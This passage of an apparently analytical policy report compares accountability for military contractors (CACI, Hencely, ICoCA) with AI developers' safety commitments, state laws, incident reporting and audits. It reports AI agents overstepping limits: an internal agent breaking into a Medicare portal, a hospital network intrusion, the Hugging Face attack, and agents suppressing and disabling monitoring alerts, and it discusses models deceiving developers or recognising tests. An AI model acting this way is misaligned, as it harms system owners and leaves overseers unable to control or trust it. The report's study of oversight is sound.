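Shah proposes enforcing the Code through American law instead. The laws that let American courts try contractors for crimes abroad apply to individuals, which leaves no clear basis for charging the company. Shah would model reforms on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes companies for bribing foreign officials, and on the arms export regulations.

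The case histories give this idea some support. After Nisour Square, prosecutors convicted individual guards, while export rules cost their employer, Blackwater, $42m. A law of this kind would also take the decision to punish away from the agency that depends on the contractor. Investigators would still have to look for evidence in war zones, and the law could not easily reach companies with no American business.

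### Companies that supply software

The Code defines a security company by what it does, whatever it calls itself. Its definition of security services includes operational and logistical support for armed forces, and mentions intelligence and surveillance. Lubin thinks some of Anduril's work may fall within this definition. Companies that only supply cloud computing, satellites or data centres are much less likely to be covered. The Code binds only companies that choose to join.

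Bernard, a former adviser to the association, notes in *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies* that the Code already protects privacy and freedom of expression, which surveillance software can threaten. He would add a duty to check whether a new technology is lawful before using it. Since most security companies buy their technology, he also wants governments and business associations to make them buy products that meet recognised standards. This could influence a software developer that never joins the association, because its customers would demand evidence about the product.

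The Code already tells companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that their goods and services do not derive from violations of human rights or the law of armed conflict. On Lubin's reading, this might justify a stronger remedy, which is to make a company give up a model that it trained on unlawfully gathered data. That would be a severe penalty for an AI developer, but a court or a customer would have to impose it because the association cannot compel deletion.

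ICoCA has made new technology one of its goals for 2024–2030. It has produced a toolkit on the responsible use of technology with the ICT4Peace foundation, and it held a workshop on drones, surveillance and AI in March 2025. It also plans to improve its ability to monitor technology companies that provide security services. In late 2025, it was still considering whether to revise the Code.

### The UN draft treaty

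A treaty could require states to regulate even the companies that don't join voluntary schemes. Shah thought in 2014 that governments were too divided to agree on one soon. A UN working group open to all states has been negotiating a text, and by March 2025 it had reached a revised fourth draft.

The draft would forbid states to hire companies for combat, detention or interrogation. Earlier versions also reserved for states the work of gathering intelligence, using police powers and passing on military knowledge. Bernard shows that the 2025 draft would instead regulate intelligence and the transfer of military knowledge as services, along with satellite surveillance and support for armed forces in cyberspace. He thinks this could cover the work of a company such as Palantir, which analyses data for armies.

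The change would bring more software companies under the treaty, but the draft would also allow states to keep buying work that earlier versions reserved for governments. Bernard adds that most of its provisions still seem to be written for armed guards of the Blackwater era. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a company's home state could stay outside it, as companies can stay outside the Code.

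## Court judgments on contractors and AI developers

A company can be sued even if it refuses to join a code of conduct, but its victims need a law that allows their claim and a court that will hear it. Three Iraqis who had been detained at Abu Ghraib spent 18 years seeking both. Their suit against CACI is the fullest test so far of what a security contractor's victims can obtain.

### Eighteen years against CACI

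CACI supplied interrogators to the prison under the computer contract described earlier. The plaintiffs were a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them. They sued in a federal court in Virginia in 2008 over abuse in late 2003 that included sexual assault, attacks by dogs and long periods in painful positions.

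Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) reports that only two of the plaintiffs' original 20 claims reached a jury: conspiracy to commit torture, and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The trial court had dismissed the claims that the contractor CACI was directly liable for torture or had aided and abetted it.

Much of the delay came from the Supreme Court's changes to the test for suits about events abroad. The trial judge dismissed the case after a Supreme Court ruling in 2013, and the appeals court revived it the next year. In 2021 the Supreme Court replaced the test the appeals court had used. CACI also filed more than twenty motions to dismiss.

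In April 2024 the first jury could not agree on a verdict. In November a second jury awarded each man $3m in compensation and $11m in punitive damages, a total of $42m. CACI denies any wrongdoing. In a brief to the appeals court, CACI (2026) stressed that the judgment made it pay, as an employer, for staff who had allegedly conspired with the soldiers who carried out the abuse.

On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict by two votes to one. CACI argued that the law the men sued under did not reach abuse in Iraq. The majority replied that the United States controlled the prison at the time, and that CACI's hiring and its attempts to cover up the abuse took place in America.

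CACI also claimed a share of the government's immunity from lawsuits, but lost that argument because it never tried to show that the government had authorised the specific acts. The company warned that the case would make judges review military decisions, but the majority said courts can decide whether conduct was lawful even when they cannot judge whether a military decision was reasonable.

### Why *Cisco* ended the claim

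The men's two claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a one-sentence law from 1789 that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations". Congress passed it after someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia and a constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. The incidents angered foreign governments, and the national government then had no court of its own for such cases.

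The statute was hardly used for two centuries. In 1980, a federal appeals court let the family of a Paraguayan teenager who had been tortured to death use it to sue the man responsible. Other victims of human rights abuses then used it to sue as well.

The statute sets out which cases a court may hear but not who has a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said that judges could create a right to sue in rare cases, but only if the rule of international law at issue was clear and widely accepted and creating the right was prudent. The March judgment against CACI depended on this test.

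On 23 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that judges may not create any new claims for violations of international law. The plaintiffs belong to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. They alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, had designed a surveillance system to help the Chinese authorities find and torture the movement's members. No court has tried those allegations.

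The majority reasoned mainly that cases of this kind nearly always touch on foreign policy, which belongs to Congress and the president, and that Congress should also decide who may sue. It made an exception only for the three offences that an English jurist had listed in 1769: violating a safe conduct, infringing an ambassador's rights, and piracy. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, said the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it.

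The majority also pointed out that Congress had already provided a remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. But that Act applies only to individuals who act with a foreign government's authority, so people suing an American company over abuse in an American prison could not use it. The Court also ruled, by eight votes to one, that victims cannot use the Act against those who merely help a torturer.

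CACI asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider. The three men replied that their claims resembled piracy claims, which the *Cisco* ruling had still allowed. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) sets out the comparison: like pirates, CACI had sought profit and acted cruelly, without any government's authority, in a place no foreign state controlled. The judges had called the company a modern-day pirate in March.

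On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), holding in a short opinion that *Cisco* had removed the basis of the claims. Judge Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that the plaintiffs had never pleaded piracy and that piracy means robbery at sea. The court held that the claims should never have gone to the jury, and it did not question the jury's view of the facts.

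The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the men could bring a different claim, but after more than twenty years the deadline has probably passed. Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'* reports that on 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. They argue that the Fourth Circuit misread *Cisco*, and that *Cisco* left open cases like theirs.

### The bomber at Bagram

Two months before *Cisco*, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) made it easier to sue a military contractor under ordinary state law. The case arose from a suicide bombing in November 2016 at Bagram, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped him for questioning, Nayeb set off the bomb. Five people died, and Hencely was permanently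 disabled.

After investigating, the army put most of the blame on Fluor. Fluor's supervisors did not know who was responsible for Nayeb, let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, and failed to escort him off the base after his shift. He built the bomb with those tools and walked around the base unnoticed for nearly an hour. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

Fluor relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In that case a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract required an outward-opening hatch, so the company could not have satisfied both the contract and the father's idea of a safe design. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaces a state's tort law in such a conflict, an effect that lawyers call pre-emption. A manufacturer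 has this defence if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Lower courts had gone much further. Under a rule known as battlefield pre-emption, the Fourth Circuit blocked any tort claim that arose from a contractor's part in combat operations under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military. The judges based the rule on a federal law that protects the government itself from claims over combat.

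The Supreme Court rejected this rule by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, asked whether the government had ordered or authorised the conduct that caused the harm. It had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Fluor could have obeyed both the army and South Carolina law by supervising him. Thomas used an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require the maker to add a safety feature.

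Justice Alito's dissent is about what will happen at the trial. Fluor will try to blame the army, which knew that Nayeb had once been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway. Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor*, reports Fluor's claim that the army also withheld its security concerns about him. A jury may therefore judge a military policy, and lawyers may question officers and ask for secret documents. Since the army is immune, Fluor might have to pay for the army's mistakes as well as its own. The court might also have to apply Afghan law, which has very little on torts.

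Alito is probably right that the army's decisions will come up. The CACI trial finished without revealing any secrets, and the Fourth Circuit found in March that the secrecy had not unfairly damaged CACI's defence. That offers some reassurance, but one trial is a small sample. If Congress prefers Alito's view, it can change the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) explains. Congress already protects contractors that test atomic weapons.

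Hencely has not won any money yet. The Supreme Court sent his case back to the lower courts, where he still has to prove negligence. He also sued for breach of Fluor's contract with the army, but he lost that claim because he was not one of the people the contract was meant to benefit, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. Dickinson's proposal to let victims sue under such contracts would have helped him.

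Another ruling, made by the Supreme Court in February 2026, may shorten future cases. The justices called the protection that contractors have when they carry out lawful government orders a defence rather than an immunity, according to Law Dork's *SCOTUS rejects private prison company GEO Group's attempt at avoiding accountability*. A contractor that loses the argument must now normally wait until the end of the case to appeal.

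### What is left for a foreign victim

*Cisco* concerns claims based on international law, while *Hencely* concerns claims based on state law. Foreigners can bring either kind, so the three Abu Ghraib detainees who sued CACI under the Alien Tort Statute might have done better under state law. They won, but then lost when the Supreme Court changed its position on the statute. Other Abu Ghraib detainees did bring state-law claims, but an appeals court in Washington dismissed those claims in 2009, in the decision that created the battlefield rule the Supreme Court has now rejected.

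A detainee abused by a contractor today could sue for assault or negligence under state law without having to prove a violation of international law. The contractor could still defend itself by showing that the government authorised the treatment. The detainee would also have to sue within a few years, and might have to rely on the law of the country where the abuse happened.

The damages might be smaller too. Virginia caps punitive damages at $350,000, and the Fourth Circuit did not apply the cap in March only because the claims were federal. Under the cap, each man's $14m award would have been at most $3.35m.

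Both rulings matter to AI companies. Cisco was accused of building a surveillance system for a government that persecutes people. A developer whose software did the same would now be safe from claims under the Alien Tort Statute. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying to keep their state-law claims against Cisco in federal court, and the result will show how much protection the company gained.

*Hencely* and *Boyle* are more relevant to developers that supply the American armed forces. *Boyle* generally gives no defence to a company that sells the government a stock product, so a developer that sold the army its ordinary model probably could not rely on that defence if the model caused harm. If the army asked for a particular safeguard to be removed and approved the exact change, and the developer told it what could go wrong, the developer would have a good argument that the decision was the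 army's. The third condition in *Boyle*, which concerns these warnings, gives developers a reason to put them in writing.

### Suits against AI developers

Courts have had much less time to consider AI. Most of the public record consists of complaints, which contain only one side's allegations, and early rulings in which a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

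The best-known early ruling concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google for negligence and supplying a defective product, among other claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue.

At that stage of the case, Conway treated the app as a product, at least where the alleged fault lay in its design and not in the ideas the chatbot expressed, and she declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. She also let Garcia pursue Google, on the theories that it had supplied a component and assisted Character.AI. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, before any jury had decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

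The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. Their claims included product liability and negligence, and they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Courts will find it hard to settle causation in any case like this, because the victim may have been ill before using the chatbot.

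OpenAI won a full judgment in a case with a much less serious injury. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge found for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the story and partly because Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. A developer's precautions may therefore count in its favour in court.

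Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity's browser agent was logging in to Amazon customers' accounts to shop for them, with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

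That case is only partly a guide to the hospital break-in, because Perplexity meant its agent to enter the accounts, while nobody told the agent in the example to enter the hospital's network. Laws on computer access usually require intent, so the hospital would have a better chance suing for negligence. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion tests another theory. It alleges public nuisance, meaning that the company endangered the public at large. Because the state brought the case, a private victim might not be paid even if the state wins.

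### The cases that judges never decide

A settlement compensates the victim but leaves the law unclear. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* mentions that one of the other Abu Ghraib suits was settled in 2012. The successor of a company that had supplied interpreters to the army paid $5.28m to 71 former detainees, or about $74,000 each. The three men who went to trial against CACI won nearly 200 times as much per person but had received nothing as of December 2026.

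The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Cisco* that few people had won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute but that many more had obtained large settlements. Counting only judgments therefore understates the statute's past effect. *Cisco* will also reduce settlements, because companies have less reason to settle claims that courts would dismiss.

Judgments are a poor guide to q, the chance in Shavell's model that a firm has to pay for the harm it does. Suppose a type of AI failure injures 100 people. Ten of them sue. Eight of those settle and two go to trial, where one wins. Based on the judgments alone, q would be 50%, but only nine of the 100 received any money. To estimate q, a researcher would need to know about the 90 who never sued, some of whom may not know that an AI system was involved.

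Delay weakens the incentive further. The jury in the CACI case gave its verdict 21 years after the abuse. If a company discounts future costs by 5% a year, a $42m bill due in 21 years is equivalent to about $15m today, even if the company is sure it will have to pay.

Judgments are much better evidence of what the law requires than private settlements are. After *Hencely*, a contractor knows that a war does not excuse it for ignoring the instructions it was given. AI developers have no comparable ruling on how carefully they must test an agent. If OpenAI and Hugging Face settled any claim between them privately, the next developer would know no more about its duties than OpenAI did in July 2026.

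## How AI companies have kept their promises and reporting duties

Until courts give more guidance, the most detailed standards for frontier AI come from developers and from a few new laws that require them to publish their standards and report serious accidents.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to have people test their models for faults by attacking them, to protect unreleased model weights and to report what their models can and cannot do. The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept these promises.

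Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that checking themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

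The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. This protection matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of their 15 possible points, judging by the average.

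A zero may be unfair to a company that guards its weights well but doesn't publish how. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and some of the 11 companies hardly train models of their own. A high score can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI came first, but none of the 30 questions covered whether a company isolates its dangerous tests, and poor isolation later led to the Hugging Face attack.

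The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company that already published a lot would have scored well without making them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each part of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. These reports would at least make it easier to separate new work from old.

### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

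At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit the most serious risks of their models. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would still have scored only 52%. Most companies did not quantify how much risk they would accept or say which dangerous capabilities would make them pause development.

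The criteria are demanding and measure documents, so a score of 35% is weak evidence of how safe a company's models are. The missing pause conditions are a more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell when a company has broken its promise.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that one careful developer's pause does not stop the others and may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

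The argument has some merit, since a pause that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier might not make anyone safer. But developers seldom have a long lead, so the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several industry leaders endorsed this, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A rule that bound every frontier developer would remove Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its own rule.

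Anthropic published the change, so critics could at least see it and object. An AI developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, unlike a security company that belongs to ICoCA, which cannot change the industry's code by itself.

### Three state laws

Three US states now require the largest developers to have safety frameworks: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

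| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for company details and the ban on false statements; January 2028 for the rest |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500m | The same | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a summary of an annual audit |
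| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1m per violation | Attorney general; up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations | Attorney general only, in the civil courts |

According to Mondaq, the laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a developer cannot escape them by moving its head office, as South African security companies did. They will probably cover more models over time, since analysts expect about 30 to pass the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

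In California, large developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists this among the law's six main obligations. The summaries are useful because a test that goes wrong inside a company can do harm long before the model is on sale.

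Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty, so the framework is binding while it is in force. But the developer can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge lawfully. The law also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less, because each added promise is another they could be penalised for breaking.

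The Illinois bill influenced OpenAI before it became law. On the day in May 2026 that the state's House of Representatives passed it, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. The laws may not last, however. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face challenges or pre-emption under a presidential order and the White House's national policy framework.

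### Europe's deadlines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It treats serious harm to property as reportable even when the harm falls below California's threshold of more than fifty deaths or $1bn in damage.

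The Act does not say how many days count as undue delay. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills the gap for companies that sign it:

1. Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
2. Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model.
3. Ten days for a death.
4. Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

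The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The first report can be short, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and must satisfy Article 55 some other way.

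The Code would treat the hospital break-in more sensibly than a rule based only on deaths. The one-day outage was hardly irreversible, but an agent entering a hospital's network with a stolen password could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it did, the developer would have had five days to report it, whether or not any patient was harmed.

### California's first year

SB 53 follows the approach named in the title of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Developers know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say.

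After a year, the measures that rely on trusting companies are further along than those for verifying what they report. Carnegie calls the law a critical first step but says California must still build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office, so they know the subject well but now have interests in it.

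The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient. The first year's record could help settle the disagreement, but outsiders can see only part of it. They can read the frameworks and model reports, but incident reports are confidential, and the emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

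California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, its main legal action against a frontier developer, relies on older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

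Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. This claim about business practices matters for voluntary standards because, if a court agrees, a developer could be liable for a public promise that no AI law required it to make. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

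### The Medicare breach

The best-documented reporting delay happened in Australia, where Parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent broke into the portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

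OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. So OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency.

OpenAI emailed the notice to an address meant for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. A duty to report would have shortened only part of this delay, because somebody also has to monitor the address where reports arrive and know whom to tell next.

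Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Wanting to be accurate is reasonable, but for those 29 days OpenAI knew about a flaw in the portal that the portal's owner didn't, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

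Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend. Many of those organisations may have had no other way of finding out. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### What counts as an incident

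OpenAI's month of silence would probably not have broken California's reporting rule. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* gives the threshold for such a risk as more than fifty deaths or more than $1bn in damage.
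3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Medicare agent killed or injured nobody, caused far less than $1bn in damage and, as far as the published evidence shows, did not deceive OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack could fall into the same gap, which is why campaigners want a lower threshold, according to CalMatters.

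The fourth category might cover less dramatic incidents. Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents did this deceptively outside a test and it raised the risk of catastrophe enough. By contrast, a break-in at a hospital might not be reportable unless a patient was harmed.

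In the hospital example, the third category probably applies, because the developer lost control of its agent and a patient got worse. But only the hospital knows about the patient, so the developer may see a network intrusion, conclude that no one was injured and send no report. A rule based on what the agent did, such as entering a network without permission, would be easier to follow, because the developer can check that in its own records.

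Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 also does not define "discover", although the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on what the word means. If OpenAI discovered the breach when its security team recorded it, the deadline was 27 August at the latest. If a company is taken to have discovered anything in its own logs, the deadline was in early July. The first reading is more natural, but it gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. The second would make them responsible for events they had not noticed among billions of runs.

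One solution would be to count the reporting deadline from when the security team finds an incident, and separately require developers to review their logs within a set time. With a two-week limit, OpenAI would have had to find the Medicare breach by 3 July.

Changing a definition in California's SB 53 requires a new law. Earlier drafts let the attorney general make rules on the definitions, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

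In September, after the break-ins, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to widen reporting to include a range of incidents in which developers lose control. The agencies recommended broader incident reporting and baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under state standards, a developer could no longer drop a safeguard by rewriting its own framework. The legislature would have to adopt these recommendations.

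Even with a wider definition, SB 53 would have had the developer report to California's emergency office, which would have helped Services Australia only if someone in California passed the report on. A separate duty to warn the owner of the affected system would have been more useful, and the developer could usually meet it with one email.

### The price of silence

California's maximum penalty is $1m per violation. Large developers have annual revenue of more than $500m, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $50bn, it is 0.002%, or about ten minutes' revenue. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for incidents like the Medicare breach, so two days of searching cost more than the maximum penalty for failing to report an incident it finds.

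A hypothetical case shows how small the deterrent is. Suppose a developer must by law report an incident, but reporting it would lose the company a $20m contract. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, in which case it loses the contract and pays a $1m penalty. Silence costs $2.1m on average, while reporting costs $20m. To make reporting cheaper, the state would have to raise the penalty above $180m or the chance of discovery above 95%.

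Hiding incidents is riskier than the $1m limit suggests. The limit applies to each violation, so a developer that hides fifty incidents could owe $50m. Hiding an incident may also anger customers and regulators more than the incident itself. OpenAI did report the Medicare breach, even though no AI law seems to have required it to.

Employees can also expose violations. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue if they are punished. DynCorp's staff in Bosnia had much less protection when they reported their colleagues. If such reports raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed in the invented case would fall from $180m to $20m.

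The EU links the penalty to the size of the company. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $50bn, the limit is $1.5bn. If the EU actually imposed a fine that large, honesty would be cheaper even with a 2% chance of discovery.

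## Inspections and audits of AI developers

A fine for hiding an incident deters developers only if somebody might find out. Inspectors make discovery more likely, and they can find a fault before it causes an incident. So far, most outsiders who have checked frontier developers did so by invitation, and the developers had a large say in what those outsiders could see and publish.

### From scope to consequence

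Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors with access to confidential information check what developers claim about safety and security. Suppose the developer in the hospital example had hired such an auditor a few weeks before the break-in. The audit would have gone roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on which systems, risks and dates the audit covers. The agent is not yet on sale, so an audit of released products would miss it.
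2. The developer gives the auditor access to the agent. An ordinary customer's access shows only what the agent does. Deeper access can show the reasoning it writes down as it works, how it behaves without its safeguards, or its weights.
3. The auditor reads logs, records of earlier incidents and the paperwork behind the decision to run the test. Interviews with staff show whether people follow the written procedures.
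4. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests to see if the results match, then tries to make the agent misbehave and to break out of the test network.
5. The auditor writes up the findings. The developer can correct factual errors but should have no influence over the conclusions.
6. The developer's board receives the full report, and the public receives a version without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
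7. Somebody acts on the findings. The developer might replace the faulty linking software unprompted, or a regulator, an insurer or a customer might insist on it.

Audit results can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. For example, if the developer replaced the linking software, an earlier finding that the network was sealed would lapse.

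Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. First, a model can do harm inside the company long before anyone sells it. Second, much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be one of the evaluators it recommends. However, the attack on Hugging Face supports the first reason, because it began in an internal test.

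### Four levels of assurance

One auditor might spend three weeks using a model from outside the company while another spends a year reading the company's records, and both could report that they found no problem. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. They also give cost figures, but these are loose guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence | What it can find | What it may miss |
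|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outside use of several versions of a model, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring faults in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1m or more | Partial access to a model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; practice that differs from policy | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
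| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, automatic monitoring, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
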